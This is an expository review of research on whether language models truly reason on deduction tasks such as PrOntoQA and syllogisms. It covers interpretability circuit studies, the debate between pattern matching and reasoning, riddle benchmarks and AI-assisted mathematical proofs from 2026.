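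The simplest way to study attention heads is to look at their attention weights. Hsiao and Dutta compared these weights in the largest and smallest models they tested on PrOntoQA-OOD. Gemma 2 9B, which could write correct proofs, gave more weight to the correct next tokens than GPT-2, which couldn't. But the two models also differ in size and training, so the weights may not explain the better proofs. A head's weights can also be a poor guide to its importance. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) describes a transformer in which one head barely showed the induction pattern, yet removing it badly damaged the model's predictions. Removing any other single head in that layer did little harm.

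Probing means training a small separate program, the probe, to read some fact from a model's vectors. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain that information, but the model may not use it. For instance, a probe might be able to read the first letter of every word, which is irrelevant to the logic.

In an intervention, researchers change something inside the model and check whether the answer changes. Because everything else stays the same, this can show causation, which examining weights or using probes can't. In patching, researchers copy a vector or a head's output from one run into another, as Aswal and colleagues did with latent tokens on ProsQA. In a knockout, they replace a head's output with its average over many questions.

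A circuit is a set of components that together perform a task. Its attention heads are necessary if performance falls when researchers disable them, and sufficient if performance survives when all the other heads are disabled. Neither test is perfect, because other heads can compensate for a disabled one.

### Llama-2 on fictional ontologies

In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues looked inside Llama-2 7B, which has 1,024 heads, as it solved two-hop PrOntoQA questions with fictional ontologies. They divided each written proof into ten subtasks, two per sentence. For the question about Max the lempus, the subtasks are:

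| Sentence | Start of the sentence | Rest of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Max is a lempus | Decide what to write about | Copy |
| Lempuses are tumpuses | Decide | Copy |
| Max is a tumpus | Decide | Infer |
| Tumpuses are bright | Decide | Copy |
| Max is bright | Decide | Infer |

The heads that mattered most for inference could carry out all ten subtasks, and did so with fewer heads than the sets for deciding and copying. About 400 heads were enough to keep over 90% of the model's accuracy. The researchers had expected to find separate circuits for deciding, copying and inferring. Their explanation is that an inference already involves deciding which word to retrieve and then copying it. The heads with the strongest influence on the answer also overlapped between the two inferences, which suggests that the model repeats the same operation.

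Four hundred heads is still a large share of the model. Many of them may be doing general work, such as keeping track of sentences, so the result doesn't isolate the heads that do the logic. It also covers only the questions the full model answered correctly. With six worked examples, Llama-2 got every step and the label right on just 35.9% of the fictional questions.

The researchers then tested whether a probe could use the vectors for two words to classify their relationship as a positive rule ("shumpuses are wumpuses"), a negative rule ("wumpuses are not red") or no connection. The probe worked on invented words absent from its training, such as "zonkify" and "quiblitz", and was most accurate between layers 10 and 15. A simple linear probe failed, so the information was not in an easily readable form. The related words came from the same sentence and the unrelated ones from disconnected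 parts of the question, so the successful probe may instead have detected which words appeared together, and whether "not" was between them, rather than a rule.

Dutta and colleagues found a change around layer 16, halfway through the network. They translated each attention head's output into the word it most favoured and checked whether that word followed the current one anywhere in the prompt. Heads in the first half mostly favoured words based on associations from pretraining. After layer 16, many more heads favoured words that followed the current one in the prompt, and all the heads that produced the answer were in the second half. The researchers conclude that the first half links related words and the second half uses those links to reach the answer.

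The translation may exaggerate the change. It reads every layer as if it were the last one, and Maltoni and Ferrara note that vectors can represent information differently from layer to layer. Early heads could be carrying information from the prompt in a form this method can't read. This objection applies less to the location of the answer-writing heads, since late layers are easier to read.

Dutta and colleagues think Llama-2 used more than one algorithm. Several attention heads wrote the same answer in parallel but drew it from different parts of the text. For copying, they relied on the question, and for inferences they also used steps the model had already written. Some drew on the worked examples, where the same invented word had a different role, so they could supply the right word for the wrong reason. However, the researchers traced the routes from these sources to the answer by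 following attention weights and the heads' outputs translated into words, without switching individual routes on and off. The evidence for several sources is good, but the evidence for several algorithms is weaker, because one lookup procedure could read from more than one place.

### A syllogism circuit that works by suppression

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, found a more specific mechanism in GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters. The model had to complete arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". An answer counted as correct if the model gave C a higher probability than B, the middle term that links the premises. The circuit works in four stages:

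1. Some heads match "all A are" with the first premise and favour B, which is wrong.
2. Induction heads pick up that B appears in both premises.
3. A head in layer 11 uses this information to lower B's score.
4. Later heads carry information about the terms to the end of the text, where C overtakes B.

So the model reaches C largely by ruling out B. Kim and colleagues call this error correction and say a human expert would instead apply an abstract rule.

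The circuit responds to the repeated term that links the premises, which matters logically. Researchers found the circuit by replacing the second B in "All A are B. All B are C" with a new letter, as in "All A are B. All D are C", which breaks the link. But an argument can repeat a term and still be invalid. For example, "All A are B. All C are B" repeats B, yet it doesn't follow that all A are C. If the circuit favours C there too, it is detecting repetition rather than validity.

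Knockouts showed that the circuit was necessary and sufficient for arguments written with letters. It also worked with numbers in place of letters and with "each" in place of "all". Kim and colleagues then tried all 15 forms of syllogism that are valid without further assumptions. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for the four on which GPT-2 scored at least 60%. On eight of the others, the model did worse than random guessing between the two candidates. These results therefore don't suggest a general ability to handle syllogisms.

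With real words, the circuit was still necessary, but it was sufficient only when the premises were true, not when they were false, as in "All people are blond". Kim and colleagues also changed only the subject of the argument, which should not affect whether the model prefers C to B. With letters, the average effect was close to zero. With real words, the model's preference for the right answer dropped by about three times its original size, enough to reverse it on average. They conclude that heads carrying world knowledge interfere with the circuit.

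The subject test is good evidence that knowledge of particular words affects the answer. The knockouts fit the explanation less well, because the circuit alone couldn't match the full model. If the other heads only biased the model towards believable conclusions, removing them should have helped with unbelievable ones, so some of those heads were probably improving its answers.

### Overlapping directions for validity and plausibility

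Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the source of content effects in ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used 1,280 syllogisms about things such as labradors, dogs and canines. For each layer l, they took the average vector just before the model called an argument valid and subtracted the average just before it called one invalid:

v_validity = μ_valid − μ_invalid

They built a plausibility direction in the same way from cases where the model judged single statements true or false. In the two main models, its cosine similarity to the validity direction was between about 0.5 and 0.64, where unrelated directions would score near 0 and identical ones 1. Two control directions, for harmlessness and for whether one category contains another, had similarities to the validity direction between −0.17 and 0.13.

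Adding the plausibility direction to a model's vectors changed many of its judgments about validity, and adding the validity direction changed its judgments about truth. These interventions show that the overlap between the two directions can affect answers. Models with more overlap also tended to have larger content effects.

It is less clear that the models confuse the two concepts. The directions controlled answers only in late layers, just before the model produced its verdict, and "valid" and "true" are similar words, so part of the overlap could come from preparing to write an approving answer. The controls don't rule this out. Having the models write out their steps cut the content effect of Qwen2.5-32B from 34.8 to 9.6 percentage points, but did not significantly change the overlap across the models. Something besides the overlap must therefore determine how strongly belief affects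 the answer.

To separate the two, the researchers subtracted the average vector for plausibility questions from the average for validity questions and added 1.5 times the difference to the model. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 34.8 to 7.2 points, while accuracy barely changed, from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model still made nearly as many mistakes, but they no longer depended much on whether the conclusion was believable. The paper reports a much larger gain in accuracy for Qwen3-14B, from 86.54% to 96.70%, but the second figure is identical to that model's score when it wrote out its steps and may be a mistake.

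### Binding arbitrary words to roles

To use modus ponens on invented words, a solver has to track which word fills which role in "every A is a B". In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Campbell and colleagues looked for such roles in Llama 3 70B. Each prompt used random words to give two examples of a pattern and the start of a third. For the pattern ABA, a prompt might be "cup road cup, tree moon tree, lamp fish", and the next word should be "lamp". The model was right 95% of the time.

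One study found three groups of attention heads. In early layers, "symbol abstraction" heads mark the role of each example's last word, A or B, by comparing it with the two words before it. In middle layers, "symbolic induction" heads predict which role comes next. In late layers, "retrieval" heads find the word that fills that role in the current example.

The main test compared examples such as "cup road cup" (ABA) and "road cup cup" (ABB). Both end in "cup", but the word is an A in the first and a B in the second. Copying the outputs of the relevant heads from one prompt to the other pushed the model towards the other pattern's answer. Since the word was the same, the copied information had to concern its role. Disabling any of the three groups of heads quickly drove the probability of the right answer to zero.

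This is strong evidence that a large model can represent roles separately from words, although the role vectors kept traces of the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest these traces may help explain content effects. The task is to complete a pattern from examples, so the result doesn't show that the model uses roles to draw a conclusion from premises.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, studied what makes these roles develop. They trained models the size of GPT-2 Small from scratch on a similar task. They then changed the vector z at the third word of the example, replacing the average for one pattern with the average for the other:

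z ← z − e_ABA + e_ABB

The flip rate is how often the model then gives the answer that fits the other pattern. It was 98% when any word could fill either role in training. In another version, each word was always an A or always a B, so the third word alone was enough to identify the pattern. Accuracy on ordinary test questions was still near its maximum, but the flip rate was close to zero. Models trained this way on 100 words failed when Li and Webb reversed the words' roles, but models with much larger vocabularies passed. Even heavily biased training therefore didn't always prevent generalisation.

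The flip rate rose sharply with more varied training data. With two patterns, it was 0% for a vocabulary of 50 words, 5% for 100 and nearly 100% for 500 or more. Using ten patterns instead of two raised the rate at 100 words from 5% to 95%. Much longer training also raised it for small vocabularies. If this carries over to deduction, PrOntoQA, with its 17 concept names, is a poor training set for learning abstract roles, and models fine-tuned on it might score well without learning them.

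The same approach worked for linking individuals to properties, a task closer to PrOntoQA. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the model should answer "tall". The flip rate on this task was 100% with unbiased training and 44% with fully biased training. A network with no attention heads also reached 100% on both tasks, so failing to find familiar heads in a model doesn't show that it lacks roles.

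### Small transformers that chain rules

After removing the letter-counting shortcut, Maltoni and Ferrara trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer to write out chains of up to five implications. They trained it on 3,072 of about 469 billion possible questions, and it answered new ones perfectly. The second layer's head completes a rule that starts with A by finding that rule in the question and retrieving its conclusion, say B. It then looks for a rule that starts with B to continue the chain. At the end, the head checks whether the target letter is among the conclusions the model has written.

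The head searches only the positions where rules begin, so it applies rules forwards and not backwards, which is an important part of modus ponens. But the rules always occupied the same positions, and every answer had five slots, some of them blank in shorter proofs. Nothing suggests that the circuit would work on a new sentence pattern or a sixth step. The evidence also comes from observing attention and decoding vectors rather than from intervening on the model, although a model with two heads has few other ways to get the answer.

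Written steps aren't always necessary. Maltoni and Ferrara also repeated a 2024 experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues, in which a six-layer transformer finds the path from the root of a tree to a given leaf. The correct first branch depends on the rest of the route, so the model has to compute the route before writing anything. It scored 99.9%. Brinkmann and colleagues found that it starts at the leaf and moves up one link per layer. For paths longer than the number of layers, it computes several sections in parallel and joins them, though exactly how is unknown. The same method could in principle let a fine-tuned GPT-2 deduce some ProsQA answers while processing the question.

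Training can reliably produce such procedures, at least in simple settings. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn a general rule for finding paths in trees when it writes out its steps. One head finds the next node, and another controls the switch from working backwards to working forwards.

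### From a matching circuit to deduction

*A Implies B* (2024), a study of Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B, describes the circuit that most closely matches the steps of a proof. One question gives the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", says which of A, B and D are true, and asks about C. In all three models, one group of attention heads finds the rule that concludes with C, a second passes that information on, a third looks up the facts, and a fourth selects the fact to cite. Interventions such as changing the query from C to E supported these roles.

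The circuit uses the relevant rule and facts, which is good evidence against recall and against a crude cue such as counting letters. It does not establish that the models deduce, because the analysis covers only the first word of the proof, and the models got just 70% to 86% of the proofs right. A neat division into stages is also not a measure of ability, since three-layer transformers trained on the same task were almost perfect even though their stages were mixed together.

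A circuit can be necessary and sufficient for answering a set of questions and still compute something simpler than the rule. Maltoni and Ferrara argue that studies of pretrained models often can't rule out a sophisticated statistical shortcut for this reason. A stronger test would include questions that resemble valid deductions but don't support the same conclusion. For example, "Only tumpuses are wumpuses" doesn't imply that every tumpus is a wumpus, but an induction head would still go from "tumpus" to "wumpus" unless something blocked it. Researchers could also use the circuit to predict which new questions the model will get wrong. If the predictions fail, the circuit is at best an incomplete account of how the model works.

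The evidence that models reason is strongest for transfer to new words. Role vectors control answers about new combinations of words, and the syllogism circuit works with any letters. There is much less evidence about transfer to longer proofs. The circuit studies of pretrained models used one or two inferences, while text-davinci-002 did worst on five-hop proofs. If Llama-2 reuses the same heads for each inference, it might make the extra inferences in a longer written proof by repeating the same computation. But it would also have to choose between valid steps more often, and these studies provide little evidence about how a model chooses when there are many branches.

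The studies are also limited by the size of the models they examined. Kim and colleagues found that the contributions of individual heads became more complex in larger versions of GPT-2. Gemma-2-27B had heads for "and" and "or" that did not seem to matter in the 9B version. The largest model in any of these studies has 70 billion parameters and was tested on completing patterns. None of the studies examined a model that does nearly as well on PrOntoQA as GPT-5.4, so the circuits behind the best scores are still unknown.

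## How researchers argue from the same results

Outsiders can't inspect the circuits of the strongest commercial models, so researchers mostly argue from the models' answers and written steps. For *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, July 2026), the journalist John Pavlus asked several researchers what the results show. Nobody denied that models trained to write long chains of thought can produce accurate and important results, and everyone accepted that failures in small open models may not carry over to the newest commercial ones. They disagreed about what process produces the accuracy and whether to call that process reasoning.

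Pavlus recalls a 1976 warning from the computer scientist Drew McDermott that a programmer who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed, without showing it, that the program understands. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince someone that G0034 understands anything. Similarly, two researchers can find out whether they disagree about facts or only about the word "reasoning" by dropping the word and checking whether they still expect different results from the next experiment.

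### Nothing to retrieve about a wumpus

Saparov and He describe reasoning as drawing new conclusions from provided facts, and they conclude that text-davinci-002 could do this "even when there is nothing to retrieve from". Spelled out, their argument is:

1. A model that answers correctly has retrieved the answer, used a shortcut or reasoned.
2. The generator makes up the facts about wumpuses at random, so the model can't have retrieved them.
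3. The distractor blocks the obvious shortcut, and most of the steps the model writes are valid.
4. So the model reasons.

The second premise is true of facts, but a model can also retrieve forms. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) showed how much a model can get from form. They replaced nearly all the nouns, verbs and other content words in ordinary passages with random pronounceable strings, but kept the word order, small words such as "the" and endings such as "-ed". They then asked models to translate this "Jabberwockified" text, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, into English. Within a longer nonsense passage, a model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair". The original, from an unpublished text, was "He dragged a second chair". From a passage that begins "In the Staught Splunk, sprarb phlaint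 has phlol", Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered an explanation of why US federal law overrides state law, although it wrote about cigarette labels instead of hearing aids.

Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 translate 150 passages rewritten with nonsense words. They scored each translation's similarity in meaning to the original, where 1 is identical. The average was 0.59, compared with 0.43 against a random passage of the same genre. A passage from *Great Expectations* scored 0.99, which must be recall. But passages from unpublished student essays averaged 0.61, not reliably below the 0.69 for matched passages that were in the training data. With only nine such pairs, the comparison could have missed a real advantage for familiar text.

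A critic of the first argument can therefore say that the model could retrieve the form of every textbook deduction in its training data. This is a good objection to the claim that it had "nothing" to retrieve, but it doesn't explain the right answers. The model succeeds on a Jabberwockified passage by working out what the English original probably was, but a PrOntoQA question has no original. A model that knows the form of a deduction can predict that some conclusion about Max should come next, but it needs the rules in the question to work out that Max is an impus and not a lorpus. Guessing at a hidden meaning would make its answers worse, since a model that took "wumpuses are impuses" for a disguised "cats are mammals" might conclude that Max has fur.

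The third premise also assumes that the written steps have something to do with how the model reaches its answer. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, calls such steps "mumblings". Quanta Magazine describes three findings that support his view. In 2025, Kambhampati's lab replaced a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. In 2024, researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. Another team found in 2025 that between 30% and 60% of the steps in open reasoning models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Kambhampati thinks the extra text makes the right answer more likely to come next, much as a person might mutter related words to jog their memory.

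These findings show that written steps can contribute nothing to a model's answer, but not that this happens on deduction questions. Some evidence suggests otherwise. Qwen 3 needed its written steps to do well on SimpleLogic. Writing dots instead might have supplied the same extra computation, but swapping written steps between general-knowledge questions made other models much less accurate, so the words mattered at least in those models.

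It is still unknown how far text-davinci-002's use of modus ponens would have extended to unfamiliar wording. Otherwise, the disagreement is mostly about what counts as reasoning. Saparov and He found that the model took valid steps but chose poorly between branches, and they concluded that it can reason because they count single inferences as reasoning. *Can LLaMa Reason?* reported much the same errors but leaned toward the opposite conclusion, because it also requires a proof that reaches its goal.

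### Failure when only the sampling changes

Zhang and colleagues argued from failure instead. Their case against BERT goes like this:

1. The right answer to a SimpleLogic question depends on its facts and rules, and not on how a tester came to pick it.
2. A model that has learned to reason will therefore do equally well under any sampling method.
3. BERT was nearly perfect on questions from its own training method and far worse on questions from another.
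4. So BERT has not learned to reason, and relies on statistical features such as the number of rules.

Nobody disputes the first premise, but the second sets a very demanding standard that people don't meet. Studdiford and Lupyan told participants that the coffee is on the table and that Ali turns on the stove, then asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. About 79% correctly chose "colder". When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% did, although the stew was also on the table. The second premise would imply that these people can't reason about what a stove heats.

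In a second group, participants who got a question wrong were much more likely to get it wrong again later in the session, and some wrote justifications for their wrong answers, so carelessness doesn't explain errors like these. Psychologists often distinguish competence from performance in such cases, since someone can have an ability and not always use it. A defender of BERT could make the same argument about the model.

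That defence needs independent evidence of the competence. People provide such evidence because, as Studdiford and Lupyan point out, a person who makes such a mistake can also recognise it on reflection. BERT's high scores on familiar questions aren't enough, since statistical features might account for them. The argument is therefore stronger against BERT than it would be against a person with the same scores.

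A model that had only partly learned a deduction procedure would also fail when the sampling changed, so the failure alone can't show that BERT counted rules. Zhang and colleagues needed their separate test with balanced questions to show that.

Later critics have used similar arguments about much larger models. "The Illusion of Thinking", a 2025 paper from Apple, reported that reasoning models suffer "complete accuracy collapse" under surprisingly simple conditions. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that those results were wrong, and blamed a quirk in how developers had trained models that are now obsolete. According to Bubeck, models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. This disagreement is factual, and rerunning the tests on newer models would do much to settle it. Saparov and He also raised a factual question when they doubted that a result about BERT extends to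 large models that write out their steps, and the later SimpleLogic tests mostly support their doubt.

The remaining question is how reliable a system must be before its successes count as reasoning. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose lab published results similar to Apple's, wants a system that can apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. We lose very little if we describe Zhang and colleagues' experiment in those terms and say that BERT did not apply forward chaining reliably.

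### Statistical continuation that looks like inference

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that a model's success on reasoning tests can't establish that it reasons, because of the way it produces text. Their main subject is abduction, which is inference from an observation to a likely cause, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. But they apply the same view to deduction. A model that responds to "let's think step by step" is not doing real deduction, in their view, and is only imitating how people set out their steps. The argument has four parts:

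1. A language model picks each token using probabilities it learned from text.
2. That process involves no explicit logical rules, no testing of hypotheses and no grasp of what is true.
3. The training text is full of explanations and proofs that people wrote, so a probable continuation often has the form of an inference.
4. Statistics alone can therefore produce a correct chain of steps, and such a chain is no proof of reasoning.

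The argument is weakest where it moves from the first premise to the second. The first premise describes a model's output, and many procedures can produce a set of probabilities. A program could complete forward chaining and then give "True" a probability of 0.99. Zhang and colleagues' hand-programmed BERT did something close to this. Whether a trained model follows rules depends on how it computes its probabilities. Mistral and Gemma contain circuits that look up the relevant rule and then the relevant fact, which suggests that some models do something like following rules.

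Floridi and colleagues themselves note that whether a process counts as random can depend on the level of description. Their example is a man named Jones who wears a suit only when his morning coin toss comes up heads. His choice of clothes looks random to other people but is predictable to anyone who knows about the coin toss. Similarly, describing a model as a sampler of tokens does not specify what happens at a lower level.

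They could reply that the model still lacks grounding, a connection between words and the things they stand for. This is a serious point about abduction. A person who sees smoke infers a fire in the world, while a model links the word "smoke" to the word "fire", and neither can confirm the explanation without going to look. Grounding matters much less for deduction about Max. "Wumpus" is a made-up word, so a human solver also has only words to work with, and anyone can check the proof from the text alone. At most, the model would need grounding for words like "every" and "not".

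It is hard to see what could count against the view as a whole, because Floridi and colleagues take failures to confirm it and don't let the following successes weaken it. They answer the objection that models sometimes beat people at reasoning tests by saying that a model may have seen many similar examples, like a student who has studied worked solutions. They expect the imitation to become more convincing as models improve. They add that reasoning models that write hidden text before answering are still completing tokens. They think a future model with a special component for abduction would support their point, because it would show that models needed one.

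In one of their replies, though, they do predict that a model that has learned templates will fail when a tester slightly alters the format, where a person would adapt. The results so far are mixed. Changing the names in logic questions did not reduce the accuracy of GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it greatly reduced that of Claude Opus 4.1. The factual claim that models rely on learned templates therefore looks wrong for some strong models on these questions and may be right for others.

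Without the prediction, the claim is only a decision not to call anything a token-completing system does "reasoning". Anyone may use the word that way, but no experiment with wumpuses could then support or refute the claim. Floridi and colleagues say they are agnostic about possible future systems.

Kambhampati holds a related but more falsifiable view, that models perform "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. In this view, models stitch together steps resembling those in their training data, usually without learning the underlying algorithm, and fail beyond what Kambhampati calls an inference horizon, a limit set by their training. Long-chain tests can check this. Staged training moved the limit a long way for a small Qwen model, but performance still fell as the number of chains increased, which fits the idea of a horizon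 reasonably well.

### People also match patterns

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas call pattern matching a key ingredient of intelligence and argue that it is a mistake to treat it as the opposite of reasoning. They argue that a "stochastic parrot", a term for a system that merely mimics language, could not translate "He dwushed a ghanc zawk", and neither could a database, because it would not contain the sentence. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) makes a similar case from tasks in which models write stories in a version of English with invented nouns, verbs or function words. Neither translating the sentence nor writing the stories requires deduction, so the results are evidence that models do more than mimic language, but they don't show that models can follow a proof.

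Studdiford and Lupyan have the more relevant argument, which is about errors:

1. Critics say that models don't reason because irrelevant changes in content alter their answers.
2. The same changes alter people's answers, and in much the same places.
3. People reason.
4. So a model's sensitivity to content doesn't show that it isn't reasoning.

To support their stronger claim, that everyday causal reasoning is largely pattern matching in both people and models, the researchers looked inside Gemma 4 12B, the model whose errors best matched people's. For each scenario, they wrote three variants that changed the relation, such as "north" to "south", and three that changed irrelevant content, such as a painting to a mountain. They then patched attention heads one at a time from a variant into the original and scored each head's sensitivity to content and to the relation. When they switched off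 the heads most sensitive to content, the model's answers quickly stopped resembling people's. Switching off the heads most sensitive to the relation reduced the resemblance less than switching off random heads did.

This is decent evidence about why Gemma resembles people. It is weaker evidence about how models get hard questions right, because Gemma was correct only 61% of the time. The idea that people use the same mechanism is an inference from the match in behaviour, since the researchers did not switch off anything in the human participants.

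The stronger claim is also hard to extend to nonsense-word deduction. Studdiford and Lupyan write that syllogisms, deduction and arithmetic do require abstraction, that this makes them difficult for people, and that people often succeed by using diagrams or written procedures. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas agree that people are capable of rigorous logic. But they point out that many of the adults they tested mistook numbers such as 798 for odd ones, even though nearly all could define an even number. They describe notation, diagrams and language itself as tools that let a pattern-matching mind handle longer and more abstract patterns.

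If that is right, a chain of thought may help a model the way pencil and paper help a person. Neither paper tests this on deduction, but it would be consistent with models doing much better when they write out their steps than when they answer at once.

The broader a pattern can be, the less "pattern matching" excludes. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas borrow from the linguist Adele Goldberg the idea that a language consists of patterns running from fixed idioms like "kick the bucket" to abstract sentence templates. Modus ponens fits at the abstract end, so if the term is used this way, they and Saparov and He don't disagree about the facts. Lupyan and Yang's finding that only reasoning models could translate Jabberwockified text well stretches the term further. Models with only basic pretraining couldn't do it, and ordinary chat models did it badly. Many people would call it reasoning when a task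 needs a model trained to work through a problem at length.

### Riddles, and models that are less like people

The second premise of Studdiford and Lupyan's argument, that people and models make mistakes in the same places, doesn't always hold. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from each of 30 well-known riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the answer is that Monday is three days after Friday.

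| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models repeatedly answered as if riddles contained tricks when they didn't, while people often missed real tricks. When Fascendini and colleagues gave models the first 40% of a riddle, some could continue many of the riddles almost word for word. Models tended to answer the original versions of these memorised riddles correctly and the altered versions incorrectly. Floridi and colleagues predict this kind of failure.

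But the models ran without their extended reasoning modes and had to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the result may not apply to models that work through a problem first. Even under those conditions, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually noticed that the trick was gone. Someone who thinks that people match patterns too can also explain the reversal: the models had seen these riddles many times and most participants apparently hadn't, so each group used the approach that its experience suggested. This explanation is consistent with the idea that both match patterns, but not with the claim that they do it in the same way.

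Poddar and colleagues have the opposite worry, and ask whether it is worth giving models excellent logic if that makes them less like human reasoners. The best models they tested judged syllogisms almost perfectly whether or not the conclusions were believable, which people rarely manage. They describe these models as "more like formal logic engines than human-like reasoners". Across all 14 models, the more accurate ones tended to show a smaller measured belief bias, partly because a model that is right 99.6% of the time makes too few errors to show a bias of more than about one point.

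The prompts told the models to decide whether the conclusion follows, so a person who followed them perfectly would look just as much like a logic engine. Studdiford and Lupyan found the same divergence on their everyday scenarios, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, well above people's 71%, and their errors resembled people's less. The two papers therefore agree that the best models are moving away from human performance. That is a drawback for a psychologist who wants a model of human thought, but not for someone who wants a proof checked.

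### What the mathematical proofs of 2026 add

In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs of points in a plane can be one unit apart. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus works with Lean, software that rules out lucky guesses by checking each step of a formal proof.

Proofs like these support Saparov and He's second premise much more strongly than nonsense-word tasks can. A model can't have memorised a complete proof of an open problem, because none exists, although it can draw on known techniques. A long proof also requires choosing well between valid steps, which is the ability text-davinci-002 most clearly lacked. Floridi and colleagues' remark that a language model "proves nothing" is hard to defend in the ordinary mathematical sense of "prove".

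When a system uses a checker, some of its success is due to the checker. Suppose a model gets 90% of its steps right and its errors are independent. Alone, it would complete a 100-step proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If a checker rejected each invalid step and the model had up to five tries at each step, it would complete the proof about 99.9% of the time. A fairly unreliable model could therefore have a high success rate with Lean. The model still has to choose which steps to take, though, because valid but aimless steps could pass every check without proving the theorem.

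Bubeck says that OpenAI's model worked out the unit distance proof in its own chain of thought, reasoning "like a human would", without the proof assistant Lean. Readers can't easily test that description because, as Quanta Magazine notes, OpenAI published a summary of the chain of thought instead of the raw text, and two human experts had rewritten that summary with the help of another model. Kambhampati accepts the proof ("We are in wondrous times") but still thinks approximate retrieval is the likelier explanation. Their disagreement about how the model found the proof is partly factual, since experiments on the raw chain of thought could show whether the answer depended on the steps.

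None of this shows how a model answers a short question in one pass. While writing a long proof, a model can try an idea, correct a mistake and start again. A model that must answer immediately whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus has only the computation in its layers, and it may rely on a surface cue, as the small fine-tuned models appear to have done on ProsQA. The same model could deduce the answer when it writes a long proof and use a shortcut when it answers immediately.

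Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, compares reasoning models to AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold works through statistical associations that nobody fully understands, and biologists use it anyway. But Mitchell also wants models to be right for the right reasons, so that people can trust them where checking is difficult. A reader can check the reasons in a written proof without knowing how the model came up with them. If the model answers only "True", the reader has no reasons to check, and would need to know how the model reached that answer to trust it on the next question.
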